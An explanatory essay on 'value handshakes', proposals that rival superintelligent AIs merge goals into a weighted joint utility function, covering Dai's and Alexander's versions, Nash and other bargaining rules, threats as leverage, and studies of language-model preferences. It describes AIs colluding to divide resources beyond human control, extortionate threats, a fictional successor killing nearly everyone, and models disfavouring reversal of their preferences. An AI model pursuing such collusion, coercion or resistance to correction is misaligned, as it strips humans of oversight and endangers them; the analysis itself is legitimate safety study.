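# Merged utility functions among AI systems and the weight given to unrepresented humans

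## What it means for AI systems to merge their goals

A value handshake is a proposed settlement between advanced AI systems that have different goals. The systems agree to pursue one joint goal instead of fighting over resources. The joint goal gives some weight to each system's original goal, usually more if that system was in a stronger position. Writers also call this a merger, by analogy with companies. The idea comes from mailing lists, blogs and forums where people discuss how AI systems far more capable than humans might behave. It is still theoretical, since nobody has observed two AI systems doing this. If it happened, it would matter a great deal to everyone else, because the joint goal would determine what happens to whatever the merged systems control, which could include most of the Earth.

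### Two AIs and one universe

In the standard example, one AI's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make thumbtacks. The goals are deliberately silly. Neither AI is hostile to the other or has any use for what the other makes, so they compete only for matter and energy.

Saying that an AI "wants" paperclips means that it has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by giving each a number, and that it acts to maximise the expected value of that number. Suppose the first AI's utility is the fraction of the universe's usable matter that ends up as paperclips, from 0 to 1, and the second AI's is the same for thumbtacks. Expected utility is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. For the first AI, a 60% chance of a universe full of paperclips, with none otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. It therefore values this gamble the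 same as a guarantee that 60% of the usable matter becomes paperclips.

Now suppose the two AIs meet. For illustration, say the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would ruin a fifth of all matter whoever won. The paperclip AI can then expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the universe from fighting, and the thumbtack AI 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. This pair of numbers is the disagreement point, which is what each party would expect to get without a bargain. The two add up to 0.8, so avoiding war leaves another 0.2 of the universe to divide. Splits of 60-40, 50-50 and 65-35 (paperclip AI's share first) are all better than war for both AIs.

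Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making it worse for another. War is not Pareto-optimal here, but every division that uses up all the matter is, including one that gives a single AI everything. Pareto optimality therefore narrows the options without determining which division to use.

### Wei Dai's message of July 2008

The proposal that AIs might merge goes back at least to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a message that the computer engineer Wei Dai sent to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, on 16 July 2008. Dai started with two ordinary companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because one side knows things that the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but raise what economists call agency costs, the losses that arise because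 a firm's managers have their own aims.

Dai's thought was that AIs might escape most of this trade-off. Two AIs could build a third whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, then hand it all their information and physical assets. The third AI would have no private aims to pull it off course, so there would be no standing agency cost. The original AIs would have to check it once, during construction, and Dai guessed that this would be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. (Others have doubted that even the easier check is feasible.)

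With two parties, the third AI's joint utility function looks like this:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the original utility functions, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the numbers that multiply them in the sum. A party is an agent who must consent to the bargain and whose utility function therefore gets its own weight. As long as both weights are above zero, an agent that maximises the sum always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome, because any change that helped one party without hurting the other would have raised the total. Dai gave no rule for choosing the weights.

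He suggested that, if the analysis is correct, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent in overall control, which would then maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions. The argument assumes that AIs have utility functions to average. Dai recognised this and replied that even a mind with other sorts of goals, such as answering philosophical questions, might come to behave like a maximiser once it had satisfied them.

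Less than two months later, Dai (2008) described a problem with the scheme in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He imagined a paperclip AI and a staple AI, each of which gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if they fight a ruinous war or split the universe evenly. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utility functions, it will pursue only the goal with the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The other AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It would accept something close to an even chance of getting its way, but a standard successor, which maximises expected utility, has no reason to toss a coin because it never ranks a coin toss between two options above the better one.

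Differing beliefs can prevent a merger in the same way. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. A try costs $1, which would otherwise buy 2 units of utility, and each AI values the contents at 3. Separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its own combination, which is more than 2, so it tries. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a 45% chance, expects only 1.35 units from a try, and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate than merge into this successor.

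Dai concluded that AIs might agree to merge into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory, and that a theory made for individuals may not suit agents that represent groups. The staple case doesn't seem to require so strong a conclusion, because the two AIs could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser of the winner's goal. Still, the case shows that a weighted sum can be Pareto-optimal even though one of the parties would never agree to it.

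### Scott Alexander's version and the name

The popular version of the idea comes from Scott Alexander's blog post *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). The post, published on April Fools' Day, uses the idea as one of five parts of a half-joking argument that something very like God must exist. The passage about AIs doesn't depend on the theology, but it assumes that the AIs trust each other and agree on the odds of a war.

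In his example, humans build the paperclip AI, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build the thumbtack AI, and the two AIs meet midway. If they went to war, either might be destroyed, and both would use resources on weapons that they could have used on paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third power destroys it, and the loser might do something desperate, conceivably destroying the universe. Both AIs might also be good enough at prediction to know the result in advance, in which case they would learn nothing by fighting.

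Two rival AIs, one aiming for paperclips and the other for thumbtacks, could sign an ordinary peace and take half the universe each. Alexander thought they had a better option, which was to merge into one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) that weights their values by each AI's strength or chance of military victory. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack AI had 40%, both would replace their own programming with that of an agreed "child" that aims for a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

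He gave two reasons for preferring this to a partition: a united front against outsiders, and efficiency. To illustrate the second, suppose one region of space can yield 10 units of paperclips or 5 of thumbtacks, and another can yield 5 of paperclips or 10 of thumbtacks. If the AIs split each region in half, each gets 7.5 units of its product. A merged AI that gives both products equal weight devotes the first region to paperclips and the second to thumbtacks, and gets 10 of each. Two separate AIs could reach the same result by swapping land, but they would have to negotiate and police the swap.

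Alexander's 60-40 mix differs from a weighted average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because a party's weight need not equal the share of resources it ends up with. In the earlier example, each AI's utility is its fraction of the universe. If all matter suits both products equally well, each unit of matter adds 0.6 to the joint total as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, so the merged AI makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI would have done better to fight for its expected 0.32. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do produce a 60-40 mix if the parents' utility functions have the right shape, for instance if each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share.

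Alexander used the name before the 2018 post, in a short story from around 2012 that he reposted as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017). In the story, a newly built AI worries that an older and stronger AI already exists, and bargains with a simulation of it. The simulation explains that some pairs of AIs do a "values handshake", in which both adopt the average of their two value systems. The deal serves as insurance, since neither AI knows which of them will turn out to be stronger. Each gives up part of a possible victory to avoid being wiped out if it loses.

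A commenter called aphyer objected that this only appeals to an AI with diminishing returns. An AI whose utility is linear in the number of paperclips would take a 50.001% chance of the whole universe over a guaranteed half. The objection is correct, and such an AI has no insurance motive. But it can still have the other motive. In the war example above, both AIs had linear utility functions and still gained from a deal, because fighting would have destroyed a fifth of what they were fighting over.

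The forum LessWrong has since adopted the name for an entry, *Values handshakes*, last edited in April 2021. The entry describes a values handshake as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. Otherwise it only quotes Alexander's 2018 passage and lists related posts, many of them about bargaining.

### Four ways to settle

Talk of handshakes and mergers tends to run together four arrangements that leave the world in rather different states.

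The simplest arrangement is to divide territory, with each AI keeping its own goal and pursuing it freely inside its own borders. In Alexander's story, the alternative to a handshake is for the stronger AI to leave the weaker one alone with its star system.

A treaty goes further, since it sets rules for conduct and needs some means of enforcing them, but it leaves the parties' goals unchanged. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives a detailed fictional example, in which three AIs end a standoff by dividing up space. An AI called Deep-2 gets 50%, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the last 25% for the United States and its allies. They jointly design a fourth AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both this deal and a public arms-control treaty. Consensus-1 polices the three AIs but doesn't replace them, and each goes on pursuing its own goals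 in its own share. Earlier, two of the AIs form what the scenario likens to a "corporate merger", with copies of both running throughout one company's systems. This isn't a merger in Dai's sense either, because the two keep separate goals. They cooperate because neither could seize power alone, and they later receive separate shares.

Mutual rewriting changes the AIs' goals. Each AI edits itself to maximise the joint utility function, which leaves two agents with the same goal. Dai suggested this for minds that can modify themselves but can't fuse, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the edit. He added that the process might stop short of a singleton, because once only two blocs remain, they have no third party left to trust.

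The last arrangement is the joint successor, Dai's original proposal, in which the parties hand everything to a new AI and cease to matter. AI 2027, an earlier scenario of AI development, describes how the handover could work without goodwill on either side. Both AIs design the successor together, then install it on their own hardware step by step while watching each other. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, and all of its opponent's. Hiding datacentres carries a similar risk, because the cheat's own converted machines would hunt for them. The scenario treats this as impossible today, but says the design step will become easy once someone can reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal. It also notes that the same procedure could install a successor that must obey a treaty. So two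 AIs that build a third have merged only if it holds their combined goals, rather than just the rules of a treaty.

### Where humans might appear in the sum

The choice among these arrangements could affect people who take no part in it. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that humans might live comfortably among much more capable machines, like pensioners in a foreign country, as long as the machines kept peace among themselves through the same laws that protected human property. Dai returned to his old idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, partly to dispute this. He argued that if AIs can combine their utility functions, they have no reason to use laws among themselves, including laws that would also protect humans. Any protection for humans would then have to come from the joint utility function itself.

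For *n* parties, that function is *U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ. In AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments believe that the successor wants both countries, and everyone else, to flourish, but its values come from two AIs that care about other things, and about a year after the deal it kills nearly everyone. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, humanity keeps the Earth and a quarter of space because one of the AIs in the bargain already serves some humans. Both stories are fiction, some of the same people worked on both, and they aren't evidence of how a real bargain would go. They raise the question of whether human interests could enter the sum other than through an AI that already holds them, and if so, how much weight they would have and what that weight would secure.

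## How several goals are combined and how bargaining power sets the weights

Dai's proposed successor maximises a weighted sum of its parents' utility functions. The parents could instead multiply their utilities, or build a successor that always helps whichever of them is doing worse. The argument for a sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It covers nearly every deal that wastes nothing, but it doesn't determine how much each parent should get, so the AIs also need a theory of bargaining.

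### Why a sum

Harsanyi was writing about societies, not machines. He assumed that every member of a society maximises expected utility, that the society's own preferences have the same form, and that the society follows its members whenever they all agree. He then proved that the society must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. (Peter Hammond gave a simpler proof in 1992, which *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post on the theorem, lists next to the original.)

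A version in *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) fits the merger of two AIs more closely. It considers one agent that acts for two principals. A policy is a complete plan of what the agent will do in any circumstances. If the principals have the same beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ for some non-negative weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.

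Each policy that the successor could follow gives each parent some expected utility, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph, with AI A's utility on the horizontal axis and AI B's on the vertical axis. If the successor can also use lotteries, it can toss a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. If one policy gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), a fair coin gives (0.5, 0.5), and biased coins give all the other points on the straight line between the two. The set of achievable points therefore contains the whole line between any two of its members. Such a set is called convex, meaning that its edge has no dents.

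Pareto-optimal points lie on the upper-right edge of the set of achievable points. Because this edge has no dents, a straight line can touch it at any of those points with the whole set on one side. For some pair of weights, every point on the line has the same value of *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, and no achievable point has a higher value. The policy at the chosen point therefore maximises the sum with those weights, and the slope of the line gives their ratio.

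Without lotteries, a Pareto-optimal policy may not maximize any weighted sum of the AIs' utilities. Suppose the successor has only three policies, worth (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) to the two AIs, and can't randomize. The middle policy is Pareto-optimal, since switching to either of the others makes one AI worse off. But no weighted sum selects it, because if the weights add up to 1, it scores 0.4 and the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. If the successor can toss a fair coin to choose between the other two, each AI's expected utility is 0.5, so the middle policy is no longer Pareto-optimal.

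Critch and Russell proved that fixed weights aren't enough if the principals' beliefs differ, as they do in Dai's example of the locked safe.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for any Pareto-optimal deal, including one that gives one AI everything, so it doesn't determine which deal to choose. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) used the theorem to defend a form of utilitarianism but conceded that they hadn't established equal weights, which classical utilitarians want.

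It also leaves open the scale of each utility. Utilities have no natural unit, because an AI makes the same choices if it multiplies all its utilities by 10 or adds 5 to each. But in a weighted sum, multiplying *U*₁ by 10 has the same effect as multiplying *w*₁ by 10, so a weight of 0.6 is meaningless until the parties fix both scales. The examples here use 0 for an AI that gets nothing and 1 for an AI that gets the whole universe. This is only a convention, and an AI could argue for a different one that favors it.

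The AIs need a rule that starts from things they can both estimate, such as the likely result of a war, and gives the same answer whatever scales they use for their utilities. They can't just agree that A is stronger and should have a weight of 0.6, because the effect of that weight depends on the scales.

### From the odds of war to a division

The best-known rule of this kind is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Take all the outcomes that are at least as good for both parties as the disagreement point. For each one, work out how much each party gains over its disagreement point, and multiply the two gains. The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product:

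(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities that A and B get from the deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities they would expect without it. Only the parties whose consent the deal needs have a factor in the product.

In the earlier example, where A has a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, the disagreement point is 0.48 of the universe for A and 0.32 for B. If a deal gives A a share *x*, A gains *x* − 0.48. B gets 1 − *x*, a gain of 0.68 − *x*. The two gains add to 0.2, the amount the war would have destroyed. Because this sum is fixed, the product of the gains is largest when they are equal, so each AI gains 0.1. A ends up with 0.58 of the universe and B with 0.42.

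This division is slightly more even than the 60-40 odds of victory suggest, because B, though weaker, can prevent peace just as easily as A can. The more destructive the war, the more this matters. If war destroyed nothing, A would get 60%. If it destroyed half of everything, A would get 55%, and if it destroyed everything, the AIs would split the universe evenly.

Nash justified multiplying by listing four conditions that a bargaining rule might reasonably meet. The result should be Pareto-optimal. It shouldn't depend on the scales of the utility functions. Two parties in identical positions should do equally well. And if the parties would choose some outcome from a list, they should also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it. Economists call this last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

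Only the product rule meets all four. To prove this, we can rescale both utility functions so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the achievable outcome with the largest product is (1, 1). Every achievable outcome must then lie on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. If one lay above it, some lottery between that outcome and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. If every outcome on or below the line were achievable, the parties would be in identical positions, so they would have to choose (1, 1). Returning to the real set removes only outcomes they wouldn't have chosen, so they still choose (1, 1).

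The condition about identical positions is the easiest to drop. Without it, the rule becomes a product of powers, (*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵅ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)¹⁻ᵅ, where α measures any advantage that A has beyond its disagreement point, such as patience. If the AIs take turns making offers and both lose by waiting, the one that loses less gets more of the surplus. With α = 0.75, A gets three quarters of the 0.2 that peace saves, and they divide the universe 63-37.

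Other economists have loosened the condition about deleted outcomes. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) derives a family of rules that still multiply utilities but recalculate each player's weight for every possible outcome, so the result can respond to shifts in bargaining power. These weights are exponents in a bargaining rule, not the weights in the successor's joint utility function, which the parties still have to work out from the deal.

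### Weight is not share

Doing this for the 58-42 deal gives equal weights, because the Pareto-optimal divisions all lie on the straight line where the two shares add up to 1, and the ruler lies flat along that line. The weights therefore don't reflect A's stronger army. A successor with equal weights also has no preference among these divisions, since each gives the same total. If the AIs raise A's weight even slightly, to 0.51, the successor gives A everything. The AIs would have to write the 58-42 division into the deal separately, because no pair of weights makes the successor prefer it.

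This happens because both utility functions are linear, meaning that each extra unit of matter is worth as much as the last. It doesn't happen if the AIs have diminishing returns. Suppose each AI's utility is the square root of its share, and A's weight is 0.6. The successor moves matter from B to A as long as a unit adds more to the weighted total if A has it than if B does. It stops when 0.6/√*x* = 0.4/√(1 − *x*), where *x* is A's share. A's share is then 2.25 times B's, or about 69% of the universe. If utility is the logarithm of the share, the condition becomes 0.6/*x* = 0.4/(1 − *x*), and A gets exactly 60%.

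| Each AI's utility from a share *x* | A's share if its weight is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 100% |
| *x* to the power 0.9 | 98% |
| √*x* | 69% |
| log *x* | 60% |
| −1/*x* | 55% |

The same weight can give a party anything from a slightly larger share of resources to everything, depending on how quickly returns diminish. The faster they diminish, the more evenly the successor divides resources, because the party with less values the next unit much more.

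Diminishing returns also change the bargain. If each AI's utility is the square root of its share, the war is worth 0.6 × √0.8 ≈ 0.54 to A, the same as a certain 29% of the universe. For B, the equivalent share is 13%. Both would therefore accept much less to avoid a war than AIs with linear goals would. The Nash solution gives A about 59% of the universe, and a successor that puts a weight of about 0.55 on A's utility would produce this split.

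The method fails for AIs with logarithmic utility. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so such an AI would accept almost any share to avoid a chance of getting nothing, and the disagreement point isn't a finite number. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give these AIs the 60-40 mix that Alexander described, but a 60% chance of winning an all-or-nothing war is no reason to choose those weights.

In general, a Nash bargain gives each party a weight proportional to 1 divided by its gain from the deal. A party that gains little on its own scale therefore gets a large weight, which reflects how little it would lose by walking away.

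An example in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, a LessWrong post about Harsanyi's result, shows how large the effect can be. Two people pool their money to buy one raffle ticket, with exotic animals as prizes. The first person values one ticket at 0.66 and another at 0.64, and would have 0.635 without either. The second person values the same tickets at 1.24 and 1.86, and would have 1 without either. The second person badly wants the second ticket, while the first person hardly cares which they buy, or whether they buy one at all. But the first ticket has the larger product of gains (0.025 × 0.24, against 0.005 × 0.86), so they buy the one the first person slightly prefers. A weighted sum would choose the same ticket only if it counted the first person's utility more than 31 times as heavily as the second person's. The commenter added that the first person would lose this advantage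 if a new ticket offered an animal that the first person desperately wanted.

In the same discussion, Dai argued from cases like this that a weighted sum adds nothing. The weights depend on which outcomes are available, so the parties have to settle on an outcome before they can work out the weights, and by then they have already done the real optimising. He also concluded that one weighted sum cannot replace bargaining afresh over each new problem, because different problems may need different weights.

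The earlier example of two regions of space, one twice as good for paperclips as for thumbtacks and the other the reverse, illustrates both his point and the reply to it. Suppose each AI's utility is the number of units it gets, and neither gets anything without a deal. If the AIs bargain over each region separately, the Nash solution splits each one in half. The implied weights make a thumbtack worth two paperclips in the first region and half a paperclip in the second, so no single pair of weights fits both. But each AI then gets only 7.5 units. If they made one bargain over both regions together, each could get 10, and equal weights are enough to produce that result.

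Others in the discussion told Dai, roughly, that parties who can foresee the range of problems ahead do better to strike one bargain over all of them, and that this bargain corresponds to a single set of weights. For AIs that plan to merge, this argument seems stronger than Dai's, because they would be building something to act for them in situations they can't list in advance, and it could use fixed weights to decide what to do. Dai is still right that the negotiation can't start from the weights.

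### Other rules for dividing the surplus

The main alternative to Nash's rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from a deal. In the war example, A could get at most 0.68 of the universe before B would rather fight, and B could get at most 0.52 before A would. Each could therefore gain at most 0.2 compared with fighting. The rule gives them 0.1 each, so the division is 58-42 again.

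The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules can give different divisions when one party's best possible gain is larger than the other's. Suppose that, for some physical reason, B can never use more than 42% of the universe's matter. This removes only outcomes that the Nash solution didn't choose, so the Nash division stays at 58-42. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, however, B's best possible gain has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, while A's is still 0.2. A must now gain twice as much as B, so the division becomes about 61-39. The rules differ on whether a negotiator who can make an extreme demand should get a concession for dropping it, and Nash's rule gives no credit for this.

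Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studied economies in which people can sometimes force through an outcome that breaks the local norm, but lose something by doing so. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the norm that a society could sustain most easily was the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money, or something else. If the same is true of AIs, assuming that they are rational is not enough to predict their bargaining rule, because the rule would also depend on how much each AI would lose by taking more than its due.

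The outcome also depends on whether the parties can pay each other. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob have to divide a pile of tokens that they can exchange for money at different rates. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give them half the tokens each. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 tokens, worth $10 each to Alice and $1 each to Bob. Then Alice gets $500 and Bob gets $50. Both would do better if Alice cashed all the tokens for $1,000 and paid Bob something between $50 and $500. If the bargain includes such payments from the start, the Nash rule gives them $500 each.

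Money also solves the problem of scale, because both parties can measure their utility in dollars. AIs with linear goals could use matter and energy in the same way.

### Why threats can buy weight

With a common currency, any rule that treats the parties alike amounts to maximising the total and splitting the gain over the disagreement point equally. In the war example, this gives A a share of ½ × (1 + *d*₁ − *d*₂). A can therefore increase its share by raising its own disagreement payoff or lowering B's.

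*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post on bargaining theory by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, gives an example of the second method in dollars. If you acquire the power to do something that you don't care about but that your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, your opponent's disagreement payoff falls by $1,000. An equal split of the gains then gives you $500 more than before, without your ever having to carry out the threat.

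In the war example, suppose A can bind itself to destroy everything if it starts to lose. A loses nothing by doing this, because it would get no paperclips after a defeat anyway. A still expects 0.48 from a war, but B now expects nothing, because everything would be destroyed even if B won. A's share of the universe rises from 58% to 74%. If the AIs have square-root utilities instead, the same threat raises A's weight in the joint utility function from about 0.55 to 0.62, and its share from 59% to 73%.

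B can make the same preparations. Then both AIs expect to get nothing from a war, and they split the universe evenly, no matter how much stronger A's army is. In the linear case, each AI has a strong incentive to get such a weapon, because having it is worth 16% of the universe to A if B has none, and more than that to B if A already has one. But resources spent on these weapons can't be used to make paperclips or thumbtacks. By the formula above, A gains by threatening anything that would hurt B more than it would hurt A.

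Diffractor regarded this as a defect in the theory, because a rule that rewards cruelty encourages everyone to invent worse ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever uses them. Diffractor suggested a different disagreement point, where each party does what is best for itself if talks fail, given what the other is doing. A war that A would fight anyway would still count, but a plan to wreck the universe in defeat wouldn't, unless A had some reason to do it apart from its effect on the negotiations.

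The post acknowledges that there are usually many such disagreement points, with no obvious way to choose among them, and that it's unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties. One commenter raised the deeper objection that an AI able to choose its policy in advance may do best with one that really carries out threats, because other AIs will foresee this and give way. Such threats aren't bluffs, so a theory that ignores them leaves out what would happen without an agreement. The commenter suggested basing the disagreement point on what really happens when talks break down, but noted that if the AIs always reach agreement, nobody finds out what that is.

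Diffractor's fuller proposal is the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. With two players, a fair coin toss decides who has the initiative. That player chooses an action, assuming that the other will respond by doing what is best for itself, and then pays the other just enough to cooperate instead. Each player's ROSE value is its average payoff over the two results of the coin toss.

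Suppose A has a button that destroys 0.1 of B's utility whatever B does. If A presses it, B's best alternative to cooperating gets worse by 0.1, so B will cooperate in return for less. But the total they have to share also falls by 0.1, which cancels out A's gain. B therefore has no reason to make concessions because of the button.

Diffractor acknowledged that the protection is incomplete. It works against harm that A can inflict regardless of what B does, but A can still profit from a conditional threat, which punishes B only for choices that A dislikes. A's plan to destroy everything if it loses the war is such a threat, since it does no damage if B gives way. The ROSE rule still limits how much A can extort, because the amount depends on how much A stands to gain rather than on how much B would suffer.

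An AI could also protect itself by the way it responds to offers. Suppose that B thinks an even split of 100 units is fair, and A offers it only 40, keeping 60. Always accepting such offers would encourage A to be greedy, while always refusing them would let small disagreements about fairness lead to war. B can instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. A's expected payoff is then slightly below 60 × 5/6 = 50, so A would have done better to offer an even split. Most deals still go through, but some fail, so two AIs with different ideas of fairness would run a real risk of war.

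The idea that a merger would reflect each AI's strength is ambiguous. "Strength" could mean the chance of winning a war or the ability to make a war unbearable for the other side, and these can give very different weights. Nobody has found a generally accepted line between hard bargaining and extortion.

### When no fixed weights will do

Even if the AIs agree on a rule, weights may not be able to express the result. In Dai's example, a paperclip AI and a staple AI each need at least 60% of the universe. A successor with equal weights would pursue only the goal with the better chance of success, so the other AI refuses to merge.

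Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because favouring one goal or the other only changes which AI loses everything. If the weights are exactly balanced, the successor is indifferent between making paperclips, making staples, and tossing a coin of any bias to decide, so it has no reason to prefer a fair coin.

Harsanyi's theorem still holds here. A fair coin toss is Pareto-optimal, and it maximises the weighted sum if the weights are at that point of balance, but simply making paperclips maximises the same sum. The theorem guarantees that the deal is among the best options for some weighted sum, but other options may tie with it, so the staple AI needs more assurance. The AIs with linear goals had the same problem with their 58-42 division. They could solve it by dividing up the matter, but that doesn't help an AI that needs 60%.

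Tossing the coin before building the successor, as suggested earlier, is a simple lottery over the weights. In such a lottery, the AIs bargain over the odds, draw the weights at random according to those odds, and then build the successor. This method can reach any point on a flat stretch of the Pareto-optimal edge, because each such point is a mixture of the corners at the stretch's two ends, and for each corner, some weights make the successor choose only that corner.

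The right odds for a coin toss depend on what would happen in a war. Dai's example leaves this open, though he said that the AI with the worse prospects should insist on something close to an even chance. In the war considered so far, the winner is left with 80% of the universe, which is more than the 60% it needs. So if they fight, the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of full success and the staple AI has a 40% chance. These chances add up to 1, so a coin toss can only match the war's odds, and there is no surplus to share.

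If the war would destroy half of everything, neither AI could succeed by fighting. Both disagreement payoffs would be zero, and the Nash solution would be a fair coin flip, even though the paperclip AI would probably win the war. If the war instead has a one-in-five chance of ruining the universe for both sides and otherwise does no damage, the disagreement point is 0.48 and 0.32, as in the linear case. The Nash solution is then a lottery that the paperclip AI wins with probability 0.58.

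A lottery makes the deal harder to keep. If two AIs toss a coin for the universe, the loser gets nothing, so it has every reason to back out as soon as it sees the result. If they divide the universe instead, both still have something to lose afterwards. The parties to a lottery would have to hand over control before the draw and trust the source of randomness. AIs with steadily diminishing returns don't need a lottery, since each would prefer a certain share to a gamble, and fixed weights can provide one.

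## Whether rival AIs could merge, and what they might do instead

The examples so far assume that two AIs can build whatever successor they agree on and trust it with everything they own. For that to work, someone has to be able to write down the AIs' goals, or at least separate them from the rest of each AI. Both AIs must be able to check what the successor will pursue and hand over control without either cheating halfway through. Both must also expect to gain more by merging than by continuing to trade as separate agents.

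Critics have questioned all of these assumptions. They have also pointed out that before the AIs can agree on weights, each has to know what the other wants and how well it would do in a war, and both have reasons to lie.

### Goals that can be combined

In the discussion of Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether AIs will have explicit utility functions. An advanced AI might act as though it were maximising something, but that goal could be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to formalise. A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, so nobody writes the goal down in code.

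Dai replied that the AIs would only need to isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes, not write their utility functions down. The successor could run both parts on each possible outcome and maximise a weighted average of the two results. He conceded that setting the weights would probably require the parties to understand what goes on inside those parts. If an AI's goals were too entangled with the rest of it to isolate, he expected it to lose out to rivals that were almost as intelligent but could merge because their goals were separable.

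That prediction assumes that merging is a big advantage, which is one of the things the critics dispute. Dai's other reply, which is harder to dismiss, is that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise, whatever form those values take. He compared this to two people raising a child, but thought that AIs would find it much easier and do it much better. However, most of the theory would then no longer apply, because Harsanyi's theorem is about parties that maximise expected utility. Without utility functions, nothing guarantees that a good compromise is a weighted sum, and there may be no number that measures how much each party counts.

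### What language models seem to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. To each model's answers they fitted a formula that gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

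P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. It gives 50% when the two averages are equal and approaches 100% as the average for *x* rises further above the other. If the formula predicts choices well, the model is choosing as though it ranked all the outcomes on one scale.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

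The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This gives some support to Dai's idea of isolating the part of an AI that evaluates outcomes, but reading a value from a network is easier than removing the component that produces it and installing it in another AI. Larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mutual rewriting involves a change of this kind, but an AI might still accept it if the deal secured more of what it values now.

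Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single scale is often the wrong description of a language model's preferences. They gave seven models every possible pair from sets of 50 items and asked which city is bigger, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should kill. If a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise, and it usually picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, it should pick *x* over *z* at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and subject. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the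 athlete.

A mixture of several rankings, with the model following one or another at random, often explained the choices better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the best fit used the equivalent of nearly five rankings for one model and one for another. An AI like the first would bring several rankings to a bargain, and a rival couldn't easily tell which one it would follow. However, all seven models were fairly small. Since Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence grows with size, the problem may be milder in the most capable systems.

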